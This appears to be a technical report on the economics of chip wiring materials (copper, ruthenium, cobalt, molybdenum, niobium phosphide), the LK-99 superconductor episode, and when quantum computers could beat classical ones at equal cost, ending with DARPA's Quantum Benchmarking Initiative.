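An electron in a large piece of copper travels about 39 nm between collisions. In a narrower wire it tends to hit the surface sooner, or a boundary between two of the small crystals, called grains, that make up the metal. Moon, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Materials Quest for Advanced Interconnect Metallization in Integrated Circuits*, give an approximate formula for a square wire of width *d*:

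resistivity = ρ₀ + ρ₀λ × [3(1 − *p*) ÷ 4*d* + 3*b* ÷ 2*D*(1 − *b*)]

Here ρ₀ is the bulk resistivity, λ is the distance electrons travel between collisions in bulk metal, and *D* is the grain size. The surface reflects a share *p* of electrons as a mirror reflects light, and each grain boundary turns back a share *b*. The product ρ₀λ determines how quickly resistivity rises as the wire narrows, and for ruthenium it is just over half of copper's. Ruthenium has four to five times copper's resistivity in bulk, but its electrons travel only about 5 nm between collisions even in bulk, so narrowing the wire raises its resistivity less than it raises copper's.

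Copper also needs a barrier, because its atoms drift into the surrounding insulator and damage it. Factories line each trench with tantalum nitride and tantalum before filling it with copper. The lining has to be at least 3–4 nm thick, and tantalum nitride has almost fifty times copper's resistivity, according to *The Effect of Ultrasonic Agitation on the Seedless Growth of Cu*. A 3 nm lining takes up 35% of the cross-section of a trench 20 nm wide and 40 nm deep, and 66% if both dimensions are halved.

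The table below combines these effects for trenches twice as deep as they are wide, assuming that *p* is 0, *b* is 0.3 and the grains are as wide as the metal. Copper has a 3 nm barrier, and ruthenium has a 0.3 nm layer to make it stick.

| Trench width | Copper, ohms per micrometre | Ruthenium, ohms per micrometre |
|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | 17 | 29 |
| 20 nm | 161 | 137 |
| 10 nm | 3,700 | 730 |

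On these assumptions, ruthenium becomes the better choice below about 23 nm. *First principles evaluation of fcc ruthenium for use in advanced interconnects* (2020) calculated a threshold of 21 nm for one crystal form of ruthenium, and Moon and colleagues expect a threshold of 17 nm. The formula underestimates resistivity in metal thinner than about 20 nm, so the bottom row is only a rough guide.

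### Delay and energy

A wire and its neighbours act as a capacitor, which stores charge. To raise a wire of capacitance *C* to a voltage *V*, a transistor has to supply a charge of *CV*. A resistance *R* limits the current to *V*/*R*, so charging takes about

*CV* ÷ (*V*/*R*) = *RC*

Resistance and capacitance both grow with length, so a wire twice as long has four times the delay. At a typical capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, a copper wire 10 micrometres long in a 20 nm trench has an *RC* of about 3 picoseconds. A wire 100 micrometres long has an *RC* of about 320 picoseconds, roughly half a GPU's clock cycle. Designers therefore route long connections through the wider wires in a chip's upper layers, or add transistors along the way to restore the signal.

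The energy follows a different rule. The power supply delivers the charge *CV* at voltage *V*, which takes an energy of *CV*². Half of that ends up stored on the wire, and the other half becomes heat in whatever resistance the current passes through. The current starts at *V*/*R* and decays exponentially, so the heat is

∫ *I*²*R* d*t* = (*V*²/*R*) × (*RC*/2) = ½*CV*²

Charging a wire turns half the supplied energy into heat whatever the wire's resistance, because a better conductor carries a larger current for a shorter time. If the wire had no resistance at all, the transistor driving it would release that heat instead. The other half is stored on the wire and turns into heat when the wire discharges.

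Better wires can still save energy indirectly. If signals arrive sooner, designers can lower the voltage while keeping the original speed. Lowering the voltage by 10% cuts the switching energy by 19%. Resistance also wastes energy directly in the wires that supply power, because current flows through them continuously. If those wires lose 5% of the supply voltage, they waste 5% of the power. *Mechanisms of Scaling Effect for Emerging Nanoscale Interconnect Materials* lists this voltage drop, along with delay, among the problems of thin copper in a chip's two lowest wiring layers.

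Moon and colleagues attribute about half of the total *RC* delay at the 5 nm node to wire resistance. Reducing that resistance by 25% would shorten the delay by about an eighth, and the chip could run up to 14% faster. In the worked example for the H100, that speedup would be worth nearly $7,800 over five years, after the cost of the extra electricity. A process step that added $1,000 to the cost of a wafer would add only about $14 to the cost of each chip. The benefit would be smaller if power or memory limited the chip, but chipmakers can afford expensive tools for better wires. A new metal that lowers yield or delays a whole node is a much greater risk than the cost of the tools.

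### Intel's experience with cobalt

The last complete change of wiring metal began in 1997, when IBM replaced aluminium with copper and cut wiring resistance by up to 45%. Twenty years later, Intel announced that it would use cobalt in the two lowest layers of its 10 nm chips. Cobalt resists electromigration, in which current gradually pushes atoms along a wire until the wire breaks. *Few Surprises as Intel, GloFo Detail Process Technologies* (McGrath, 2017) reported a five- to tenfold improvement in electromigration and half the resistance in vias, the vertical connections between layers.

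WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology* instead says that the resistance of the lines themselves halved. McGrath's version is more likely to be right, because Intel later showed that a copper-alloy line had only 25% less resistance than a cobalt one. Moon and colleagues likewise say that Intel accepted worse lines in return for better vias and longer life.

Cobalt was not expensive to use. Factories can deposit it by electroplating, as they do copper, and the high temperatures of chip manufacture are not a particular problem. But Intel's 10 nm node was late. Electronic Design reported that the company's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told analysts yields were improving more slowly than expected. WikiChip Fuse mentions speculation that cobalt was one cause. Intel was also trying to print very closely spaced wires without EUV lithography, so it isn't clear how much of the delay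 was due to cobalt.

For its next node, Intel 4, the company went back to copper, with a thin cobalt coating. These wires have 15% less resistance than cobalt ones and last longer than ordinary copper-alloy wires. According to James, a fellow at the analysis firm TechInsights, the wires kept the product of resistance and capacitance close to that of the previous node even though the dimensions had changed.

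### Ruthenium and molybdenum in production

Ruthenium entered mass production as a lining for copper wires. Applied Materials, which makes chip-factory equipment, sells a process that mixes ruthenium with cobalt to make a lining 2 nm thick, a third thinner than before. The company says this lowers line resistance by up to 25%. That is plausible, since thinning the lining from 3 nm to 2 nm lowers the resistance of a 20 nm copper line by 23% in the model above. Applied Materials also says that all the leading processor makers have adopted the process for 3 nm chips (TechSpot).

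Wires made entirely of ruthenium are harder to produce, and by December 2026 no chipmaker appeared to have announced them in volume production. Ruthenium is difficult to electroplate because it oxidises in water and helps split the water, releasing hydrogen. It can also peel away during polishing unless it has an adhesion layer. Heat is less of a problem. In one test, ruthenium nanowires spent three hours at 450 °C without spreading into the surrounding silica, so they may not need a thick barrier.

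Grain boundaries cause most of the scattering in ruthenium wires, according to *Finite Size Effects in Highly Scaled Ruthenium Interconnects* (2017), so larger grains should lower resistivity. Manufacturers can get larger grains by depositing a continuous film, heating it to grow the grains, and then etching the wires out of it. Moon and colleagues report that wires made this way had 30% lower resistivity than ruthenium deposited in trenches. But factories make copper wires by filling trenches, so they would need different equipment and would have to learn to get good yields from it.

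The price of ruthenium hardly affects the cost of a wafer. A 40 nm film covering a 300 mm wafer weighs about 0.035 grams. At a deliberately high price of $100 a gram, it costs $3.50. Even if nine-tenths of the ruthenium were wasted, the metal would cost $35, while a wafer at the 2 nm node sells for about $30,000.

Molybdenum mainly replaces tungsten, in places where factories do not use copper, such as the contact between a transistor and the first layer of wiring. Applied Materials' *Powering the Next Era of Contact Scaling with ALD Molybdenum* reports that molybdenum contacts had about 15% lower resistance than the best tungsten ones in test structures, and that several customers have received the company's tools for producing advanced processors. That reduction is smaller than the one from a method of depositing tungsten without a barrier, which Applied Materials introduced in 2020 and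 which lowered contact resistance by more than 40% in early use.

Flash memory chips also use molybdenum, in the word lines that select rows of memory cells. A Micron executive credited a tool from Lam Research with making mass production possible (Reuters). Counterpoint Research, in an article that draws on Lam's own material, reports that molybdenum cuts word-line resistance by more than 50% compared with tungsten. The main cost is new equipment. Ashtiani (2026), a Lam executive, explains in *Scaling 3D chips with molybdenum-based metallisation* that the molybdenum compound is a solid, so the tool has to vaporise it and control its temperature precisely. Ashtiani expects chipmakers to use molybdenum only in the layers where thin films conduct worst.

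### Niobium phosphide

Niobium phosphide films become less resistive as they get thinner, according to measurements published in *Science* in January 2025. The material is a topological semimetal, which conducts better at its surfaces than inside, and thinning a film removes some of the poorly conducting interior while leaving the surfaces. Khan, Ramdas and colleagues (2024), in *Surface conduction and reduced electrical resistivity in ultrathin noncrystalline NbP semimetal*, measured a resistivity of about 200 µΩ·cm for a film 80 nm thick and 51 µΩ·cm for one 1.5 nm thick, both including a 4 nm layer of niobium underneath. After subtracting the niobium's contribution, the thinner film had a resistivity of 34 µΩ·cm, compared with typical values near 100 µΩ·cm for ordinary metals of similar thickness.

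A related compound, niobium arsenide, conducts better but is much harder to make. In *Surface-dominant transport in Weyl semimetal NbAs nanowires for next-generation interconnects*, Cheon, Kiani and colleagues (2025) pressed it into 40 nm pores for three hours at 700 °C, hot enough to ruin a finished layer of transistors. The table compares both compounds with the metals that Moon and colleagues reviewed. The copper figure is the bulk value multiplied by ten, based on their estimate of a tenfold rise.

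| Conductor | Size | Resistivity (µΩ·cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Copper line | 10 nm wide | About 17 |
| Cobalt nanowire | 30 nm across | 15.3 |
| Cobalt nanowire | 16 nm across | 39.7 |
| Ruthenium line | 200–300 nm² in cross-section | 12–17 |
| Ruthenium line | 58 nm² in cross-section | 27 |
| Niobium arsenide nanowire | 40 nm across | 9.7 |
| Niobium phosphide film with niobium layer | 5.5 nm thick in total | 51 |
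| Niobium phosphide film alone | 1.5 nm thick | 34 |

The niobium layer makes the result less promising for practical wiring. By these figures, it takes up nearly three-quarters of the thinnest sample's thickness and carries about 59% of its current. The 58 nm² ruthenium line, equivalent to a square about 7.6 nm on a side, has roughly half the resistivity of the complete niobium stack. The test strips were also 100 micrometres wide. A real wire's side walls would be much closer together, and nobody yet knows how much they would help or hinder conduction.

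The best argument for niobium phosphide is that factories could probably make it. Khan and colleagues deposited it by sputtering, a common factory method, at 400 °C, which finished transistors can survive. The film does not have to be a perfect crystal, and its resistivity changed by less than 10% after four days uncovered in air. But nobody has shown what yield a factory could get or how long the wires would last. Stanford University's *A new ultrathin conductor for nanoelectronics* (2025) describes it as a candidate for only the thinnest connections, since copper is still better in thicker ones. One of the researchers, Xiangjin Wu, thinks the industry will adopt such materials only if they become better conductors.

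### LK-99

On 22 July 2023, South Korean researchers posted two papers about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. They claimed it was a superconductor at normal pressure up to about 400 kelvin (127 °C). Their evidence included a sharp drop in resistance and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet. The recipe was simple enough for laboratories around the world to try within days.

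Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023), in *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, followed the recipe for LK-99 and reproduced its electrical and magnetic effects, but not the levitation. They traced the effects to copper sulphide, an impurity whose crystal structure changes at about the temperature where the effects appear. Pure copper sulphide showed the same effects, while LK-99 without it showed none and had a resistivity of more than 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres, which makes it an insulator. Puphal, Akbar and colleagues (2023), in *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb₁₀₋ₓCuₓ(PO₄)₆O*, grew pure crystals and also found them highly insulating. Monash Lens' *Hopes fade for ‘room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99, but quantum zero-resistance research continues* attributes the partial levitation to ordinary magnetism of the kind found in iron.

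Ching-Wu Chu and Liangzi Deng, who led the Houston group that found the impurity, have since raised the record for superconductivity at normal pressure to 151 kelvin, or −122 °C (Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*). The material stays in the state required for this superconductivity for at least three days if kept at 77 kelvin. The record is still about 140 °C below room temperature.

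### What a room-temperature superconductor could save

A cheap room-temperature superconductor could at most double the speed of ordinary chips, by removing the half of the *RC* delay that comes from wire resistance. The transistors would still give off heat and the switching energy would stay the same, so an H100 running twice as fast would need about 1,400 watts instead of 700. On the worked example's figures, each operation would cost 47% less, which is about how much AI chips improved every year and a half from 2023 to 2025. The full gain would also require memory that was twice as fast.

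The material would also have to carry enough current. Every superconductor has a critical current, above which its resistance returns. Charging the 10-micrometre wire from the earlier example to 0.7 volts in 10 picoseconds takes about 140 microamperes. In a wire 20 nm wide and 40 nm high, that is 17.5 million amperes per square centimetre. Copper nanowires can carry about 100 million amperes per square centimetre before they fail, but a superconductor with a limit of one million could not carry enough current for this wire. The manufacturing process could rule out a material as well. The recipe for LK-99 required ten hours at 925 °C, which would destroy the transistors beneath the wires.

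Sam Stanwyck, a physicist at NVIDIA, expected a room-temperature superconductor to be used first in the links inside supercomputers, because most of a computer's power goes into moving bits. But Stanwyck did not expect a dramatic jump in available computation (The Decoder's *What LK-99 could have meant for HPC, quantum and AI*). The ½*CV*² rule supports that caution for wires on a chip. A superconductor could help more in the longer links between chips, where resistance weakens signals and the circuits at each end use power to restore them.

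Delivering power would be an easier use but would save less money. An H100 running at 0.8 volts would draw about 875 amperes. A superconducting strip with a cross-section of less than one square millimetre could carry that even if its limit were only 100,000 amperes per square centimetre. If a quarter of a data centre's electricity were lost between the grid and the transistors, and the superconductor saved all of it, an H100's hourly cost would fall by 2.2 cents out of $1.33, or 1.6%. The true saving would be smaller because voltage converters also lose energy in their transistors and magnetic parts. Where grid power is scarce, the same grid connection could supply up to a third more chips.

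The largest energy saving would come from superconducting logic that needed no refrigerator. Removing the refrigerator from imec's design would save 500 watts for every watt the chips use. But thermal noise is 71 times as strong at room temperature as at 4.2 kelvin, so each switch would need 71 times the energy to be equally reliable, and its critical current would have to rise from 10 microamperes to about 0.7 milliamperes. The uncooled design would therefore be about seven times as efficient as the cooled one, and roughly 300 times as efficient as a GB300 installation. Unless the machine was also faster or cheaper to build, its owner would save at most a little over a quarter of the total cost.

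Operating at room temperature would also let designers put ordinary memory right beside the logic, which is difficult in a cooled machine because it can remove only a little heat. The memory would then use most of the power. At 4 picojoules per bit, reading data as fast as an H100 does takes about 107 watts. A superconducting processor that needed data at the same rate would therefore cut the H100's 700 watts by a factor of 6.5 at most, even if its logic used no energy.

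## Quantum computers: when a better algorithm pays for a slower machine

A quantum computer is far slower than a silicon chip at each operation, but it can solve some problems in far fewer operations. For breaking a common kind of encryption, the reduction is so large that the machine's price hardly matters. The reduction is much smaller for searching and many kinds of optimisation, and ordinary chips would usually finish sooner for the same money. Quantum computers are poorly suited to training neural networks, which consists mostly of simple arithmetic on huge amounts of data.

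All these comparisons rest on estimates, since nobody has yet built a quantum computer large and reliable enough for such work. An American government programme is testing whether any company can build one worth its cost by 2033.

### Qubits and error correction

A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, while an ordinary bit is always one or the other. A full description of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, one for each pattern of 0s and 1s. Reading the qubits gives just one of these patterns at random. The probability of getting a pattern is the square of the size of its amplitude, so a quantum algorithm has to shrink the amplitudes of wrong answers and enlarge those of right ones before anyone reads the qubits.

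Qubits typically make an error about once in a thousand operations, but useful algorithms need millions or billions of operations. Engineers therefore use many physical qubits to hold one logical qubit and constantly check them for errors. Choi, Moses and Thompson (2023), in *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare*, assume 1,000 physical qubits for each logical qubit and 100 physical operations for each logical operation.

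Error correction also slows the computer down. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimated how long a superconducting machine would need for a Toffoli gate, a basic step of ordinary logic. One round of error checking takes about 1 microsecond, and the gate takes

5.5 × 30 × 1 microsecond ≈ 170 microseconds

where 30 is the code distance, which determines how many errors the code can withstand at once. A 3 GHz processor completes a cycle in a third of a nanosecond, about 500,000 times as fast. A machine built from trapped ions would need about 17 milliseconds per gate, a hundred times longer than the superconducting one.

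### Two kinds of advantage

Choi, Moses and Thompson distinguish quantum advantage from quantum economic advantage. A quantum computer has a quantum advantage on a problem if it solves the problem faster than any classical (non-quantum) computer. It has a quantum economic advantage if it solves the problem faster than a classical computer that costs about as much. A $10 million quantum computer could be slower than a $500 million supercomputer on some problem and still be the fastest machine for that problem that $10 million can buy.

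For a quantum computer to have an economic advantage, the problem must be feasible, meaning that the machine has enough working qubits to run it. There must also be an algorithmic advantage, meaning that the better algorithm saves enough steps to make up for each step being slower and more expensive. Larger problems increase the algorithmic advantage but usually need more qubits, so the first useful machines may help with only a narrow range of problem sizes.

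Let *C* be the number of classical operations that a buyer gives up for each quantum operation. If a problem of size *n* takes *f*(*n*) classical steps and *g*(*n*) quantum steps, the two computers break even when

*f*(*n*) = *C* × *g*(*n*)

Choi and colleagues estimate *C* in two ways. The first compares only speed. A 5 GHz processor is 2,500 times as fast as a 2 MHz quantum chip, and error correction raises that ratio to between 10⁵ and 10⁶. The second compares operations per dollar. They divide the output of a 127-qubit chip by IBM's rental price of $1.60 a second, which gives about 10⁸ operations per dollar. An Amazon server provides 10¹⁴ operations per dollar, so the ratio is 10⁶, or 10⁸ with error correction. They use 10⁶ as their main case.

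That comparison is too favorable to the quantum computer if the job suits a GPU. In the worked example for the H100, a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations, 10,000 times as many as on Amazon's server, so *C* is about 10¹².

### Searching with Grover's algorithm

To find the one right item in an unsorted list of *N*, a classical computer has to check the items one by one, which takes up to *N* steps. Grover's algorithm starts with every item at the same amplitude, 1/√*N*. Each step flips the sign of the right item's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which raises the right item's amplitude by about 2/√*N*. After roughly √*N* steps, a measurement almost certainly gives the right item.

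With *C* at 10⁶, the classical search costs *N* and the quantum search costs 10⁶√*N*. They break even when

*N* = 10⁶√*N*, so √*N* = 10⁶ and *N* = 10¹²

The break-even size is always *C*². If *C* is 10⁹, the list has to contain 10¹⁸ items. At the GPU ratio of 10¹², it would have to contain 10²⁴, so a cost ratio a thousand times higher makes the smallest worthwhile search a million times larger.

Choi and colleagues give the example of searching for a DNA sequence. A human genome has about 10⁹ letters, so a search would have to cover more than a thousand genomes before the quantum computer was the better choice. The computer needs only about 40 logical qubits to number 10¹² positions. Choi and colleagues extrapolated from IBM's plans and expected enough physical qubits for this by 2026 or 2027. But IBM is now aiming for 2029 for its first fault-tolerant machine, one that can correct its own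 errors well enough for long calculations.

Loading the data can cancel the speedup. Reading *N* letters of DNA into the machine takes *N* steps, as many as the classical search. The speedup remains if many searches use the same data and the machine has quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let it look up many stored items in superposition. It also remains if the computer can calculate each item instead of looking it up. For example, 40 yes-or-no choices have about 10¹² possible combinations, which the computer doesn't need to store. But each step of the search then requires a calculation that takes many operations.

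Adding quantum computers speeds up a search less than adding classical ones. If *P* quantum computers each search an equal share of the list, each has *N*/*P* items and needs √(*N*/*P*) steps, so the search is only √*P* times as fast. A hundred classical computers cut the time by a factor of 100, but a hundred quantum computers cut it only by a factor of 10, so the whole job costs ten times as much as it would on one. The break-even size grows to *P* × *C*². A search of 10¹⁸ items takes one quantum computer 10⁹ steps, or about two days at one Toffoli gate per step. Finishing in half an hour would take about 10,000 machines, and at a *C* of 10⁹ the break-even size would be 10²² items.

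### Factoring with Shor's algorithm

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Shor's algorithm finds the factors from a repeating pattern. For example, when the powers of 2 are divided by 15, the remainders are 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, 2² is 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a 2,048-bit number, the usual size for RSA, a classical computer can't find the length of the pattern in any reasonable time, but a quantum computer can because it works on all the powers at once and the amplitudes of wrong lengths cancel.

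The largest RSA number publicly known to have been factored by 2020 had 829 bits and took about 2,700 core-years. Choi and colleagues estimate from this that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take a classical computer 10¹⁶ processor-years. At about 17 cents per core-hour, the Amazon price they use elsewhere, that would cost more than 100,000 times the world's yearly economic output. Shor's algorithm would need only 10⁷ to 10⁸ operations, not counting error correction. Even if each quantum operation cost a trillion times as much as a classical one, the quantum computer would still be far cheaper.

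The table applies the break-even formula to several kinds of speedup.

| Classical steps | Quantum steps | Break-even size, *C* = 10⁴ | *C* = 10⁶ | *C* = 10⁸ | *C* = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eⁿ | *n*³ | 18 | 23 | 28 | 39 |
| *n*³ | *n* | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10⁶ |
| *n*² | *n* | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| *n* | √*n* | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁴ |

With an exponential speedup, as in the top row, a hundred-million-fold increase in *C* only about doubles the break-even size. Someone must still be willing to pay the factoring machine's price for the messages it decrypts. That market may shrink, since newer encryption methods don't depend on factoring.

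### Why a quadratic speedup is too small

Grover's algorithm gives a quadratic speedup, meaning that the classical computer needs the square of the number of steps. Babbush and colleagues, who work at Google, asked how long a quantum computer would have to run before a speedup of this kind paid off. Suppose it evaluates some function *M* times, while a classical computer has to do so *M*^*d* times, where *d* is 2 for a quadratic speedup. One evaluation takes *t*_Q on the quantum computer and *t*_C on a classical processor, and running many processors together makes the classical job *S* times as fast. The computers tie when

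*M* × *t*_Q = *M*^*d* × *t*_C ÷ *S*

which gives a break-even running time of

*t*_Q × (*t*_Q × *S* ÷ *t*_C)^(1/(*d* − 1))

Babbush and colleagues applied this to two functions. The first is a simple function, used as a lower limit, that needs only 100 Toffoli gates. It takes 17 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 33 nanoseconds on an ordinary processor. The second is a step of simulated annealing, a method for finding good solutions to problems such as scheduling by trying random changes. With 512 variables, the step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on the ordinary processor.

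| Speedup | *S* | Break-even time, simplest function | Break-even time, simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | 2.4 hours | 320 days |
| Quadratic | 1,000 | 100 days | 880 years |
| Quadratic | 1 million | 280 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 1 million | 3.4 hours | 40 days |
| Quartic | 1 million | 2.3 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Simulated annealing has no known quartic speedup, so the lower right-hand figure only illustrates how much the power of the speedup matters. Faster error correction would help a great deal, because the break-even time for a quadratic speedup falls with the square of the gate speed. With *S* at 1,000, gates ten times as fast would cut the break-even time for simulated annealing from 880 years to 8.8 years, and gates a hundred times as fast would cut it to 32 days. Babbush and colleagues think that a thousandfold improvement would probably take a major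 breakthrough.

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, reached the same conclusion with more optimistic assumptions about the quantum computer. They compared a single chip the size of NVIDIA's A100 with a hypothetical future quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits and takes 10 microseconds per operation.

| | A100 | Future quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
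| 16-bit multiply-and-add operations per second | 195 trillion | 10,500 |
| Simple logic operations per second | 4,992 trillion | 235,000 |
| Data read or written, gigabits per second | 10,000 | 1 |

They then set a limit of about two weeks for a useful calculation and worked out how much computation each function evaluation could involve, this time comparing the quantum computer with a specialised chip that has as many transistors as the A100. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer could perform only 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication per evaluation, or 68 simple logic operations, which is too few for any realistic problem. A cubic speedup would allow 45,800 multiplications per evaluation, and a quartic one 2.8 million.

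This comparison ignores price, and including it makes the result much worse for the quantum computer. For a function consisting of a single multiplication, the quantum computer would break even with one specialised chip after about two months. An H100 is nearly as fast as that chip. If the quantum computer rented for $7,000 an hour, the same money would rent about 2,400 H100s at late November 2026 prices, and breaking even would take more than a century even if the H100s ran at only 40% utilisation.

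### When each algorithm might pay off

*Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) presents a public tool that applies Choi and colleagues' method. Users enter a company's plans for adding qubits and assumptions about error correction, speed and price, and the tool estimates when a quantum computer will first beat a classical one of equal cost. The dates below are calculated as if the companies will meet their own plans.

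| Company | Type of qubit | First advantage in search | First advantage in factoring | Factoring a 2,048-bit number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Superconducting | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 |
| IonQ | Trapped ions | 2030 | 2029 | 2033 |
| QuEra | Neutral atoms | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |

Mejia and colleagues think these plans are too optimistic, especially QuEra's. QuEra was still in the planning stage of the government programme in October 2026, which supports their doubts.

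They found that the date for factoring a 2,048-bit number changes little when the assumptions about speed and price change. A quantum computer with enough qubits easily outperforms a classical one at this task, so the date depends mainly on how soon companies can build a machine that large. The date for Grover's algorithm depends heavily on speed, price and the size of the search. Their test case was a search of 10²⁰ items, roughly the number a future Bitcoin-mining centre might check in a second.

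By the calculator's formula and starting values, that search would break even after about 29 years on IBM's hardware and 71 years on IonQ's if quantum computers gain 10% a year on classical ones in both speed and cost. At 5% a year, both waits would roughly double. Computation per dollar on AI chips has been growing about 49% a year, so quantum computers would have to improve by about 66% a year to gain 10% on them.

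### Resource estimates and prices in 2026

The number of physical qubits needed to break RSA has fallen much faster than Choi and colleagues' fixed ratio of 1,000 to 1 would suggest. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) reports that the estimate fell from about a billion in 2010 to a million in 2025. In February, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) reduced it to 100,000 by using a newer family of error-correcting codes that packs more logical qubits into the same hardware. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimated 22,593 qubits and a running time of 3.14 days. Cat qubits suppress one of the two main kinds of error in the hardware itself, so the code has fewer errors to correct.

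Using fewer qubits doesn't necessarily make a calculation cheaper, because a smaller machine may have to run longer. A well-known 2019 estimate by Gidney and Ekerå was 20 million qubits for 8 hours, or about 6.7 million qubit-days. The cat-qubit design uses 885 times fewer qubits, but its total of about 71,000 qubit-days is only 94 times lower. The half-million-qubit design deliberately uses more qubits than the newer codes require, because those codes are likely to slow the machine down.

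If savings like these made every quantum operation a hundred times cheaper, the break-even size for Grover's algorithm would fall by a factor of 10,000. It would still be 10²⁰ items, down from 10²⁴. All these designs are also far beyond current hardware. Atom Computing, one of the leading companies, says its largest systems have a little over 1,200 physical qubits.

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer consider chemistry the most promising use, because molecules obey quantum mechanics and can be described with little data. According to *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026), machines that can perform 10⁹ to 10¹² operations should have a broad practical advantage in chemistry and other fields. Performing that many operations one at a time, at 170 microseconds each, would take between two days and more than five years, so the longer calculations will need faster gates or many gates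 working at once.

Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, put prices on such calculations. For seven molecular systems, they estimated the cost of finding the lowest energy on classical processors and the time a quantum computer would take. The break-even rent for the quantum computer is

price per core-hour × classical core-hours ÷ quantum hours

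They compared Amazon's price of about 4 cents per core-hour with the $7,000 an hour it costs to reserve IonQ's 36-qubit Forte machine through Amazon. The table shows four of the seven systems.

| System | Physical qubits needed | Quantum running time | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron–sulphur cluster (Fe₄S₄) | 7.6 million | 1.0 days | About $170 |
| Ruthenium catalyst, 100 orbitals | 9.4 million | 4.8 days | About $0.11 |
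| Ruthenium catalyst, 150 orbitals | 18.1 million | 8.7 days | Up to $1,388 |
| FeMoco | 15.7 million | 1.4 days | $721 to $12,114 |

If a quantum computer costs $7,000 an hour, classical computers are cheaper for six of the seven. The exception may be FeMoco, a cluster of metal atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The two ruthenium rows also show that size is a poor guide to which computer is cheaper. The 100-orbital catalyst is much larger than the iron–sulphur cluster, yet classical methods handle it so easily that a quantum computer would have to be almost free to compete.

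Whether a quantum computer would be cheaper for FeMoco depends on the best available classical method. A quantum run would cost about $232,000 at the reference price. One study projected that a classical calculation would take 4.08 billion core-hours, which would cost $168 million at Amazon's rate. A different classical method reportedly took about 1.4 million core-hours, which would cost about $56,000. If the cheaper result is accurate enough, the quantum computer would be more expensive at this price even for FeMoco, its best case.

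The price of $7,000 an hour is itself optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, because it is for a machine with 36 qubits and the calculations need millions. Rented continuously at that rate for five years, a machine would bring in $307 million, which would have to cover construction, operation, the maker's profit and, if the qubits were superconducting, refrigeration. At $1,388 an hour, the most that any of the other six systems could justify, it would bring in $61 million.

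### A model in which the quantum company profits anyway

*Quantum Economic Advantage* (Bova, Goldfarb and Melko, 2023, *Management Science*) reaches a more favourable conclusion about quadratic speedups. It models a market in which one quantum company and one classical company sell the same answers. Each company chooses how much to invest in larger machines and then how much computing time to sell. An answer that costs the quantum company *c* costs the classical company *c*², because Grover's algorithm needs only the square root of the number of steps a classical algorithm needs.

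In the simplest example, no customer will pay more than 20 for an answer. If *c* is 5, the classical company's cost is 25, so it can't sell at a profit, and the quantum company has the market to itself even though a classical computer could do the same calculation. If *c* is 3, both companies can sell, but the quantum company earns about 59 and the classical one about 3. In a fuller version of the model, the quantum company can earn more than the classical one even when it pays more to enlarge its machine.

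The mathematics is sound, and it supports Choi and colleagues' point that a quantum computer can be useful without beating every classical one. But in the model, a quantum step costs no more than a classical step. If it costs *C* times as much, the quantum company pays *C* × *c* per answer and has the lower cost only when *c* is greater than *C*. In the example with *c* at 5, the quantum company couldn't sell at a profit if *C* were 4 or more, and realistic estimates of *C* start at 10,000.

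Bova and colleagues suggest that quantum companies could do well where customers need answers within seconds, as in financial trading. Babbush and colleagues' figures imply that a quadratic speedup is least useful there, because even for the simplest function a quantum computer must run for hours to match a single classical processor. Bova and colleagues also note that many quantum algorithms offer larger speedups than Grover's quadratic one. Their conclusion is more convincing for those algorithms, as long as no one finds a faster classical method.

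### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

Through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which began in mid-2024, the defence research agency DARPA is testing whether any company can build a quantum computer whose "computational value exceeds its cost" by 2033. DARPA evaluates each company separately, so any number of them could pass, including none.

| Stage | What the company does | Length | Maximum award |
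|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describes a plausible design for a useful machine | Six months | $1 million |
| B | Produces a research plan, with its risks and the prototypes needed | One year | $15 million |
| C | Works with government testers to check that the machine can be built and will work | Several years | $300 million |

DARPA has evaluated more than 20 organisations. Eleven had reached Stage B by November 2025, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025). On 7 October 2026 the agency moved four companies into Stage C, where Microsoft and PsiQuantum already were, having come through an earlier pilot programme. The six are using different kinds of qubit:

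- Atom Computing: neutral atoms
- Diraq: electron spins in silicon
- IBM: superconducting circuits
- IonQ: trapped ions
- Microsoft: topological superconducting qubits
- PsiQuantum: particles of light

If all six received the maximum, Stage C would cost $1.8 billion, but the money is not guaranteed. *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage* (Edwards, 2026) reports that IonQ's agreement runs through 2029 and that anything beyond the first payment depends on future government budgets.

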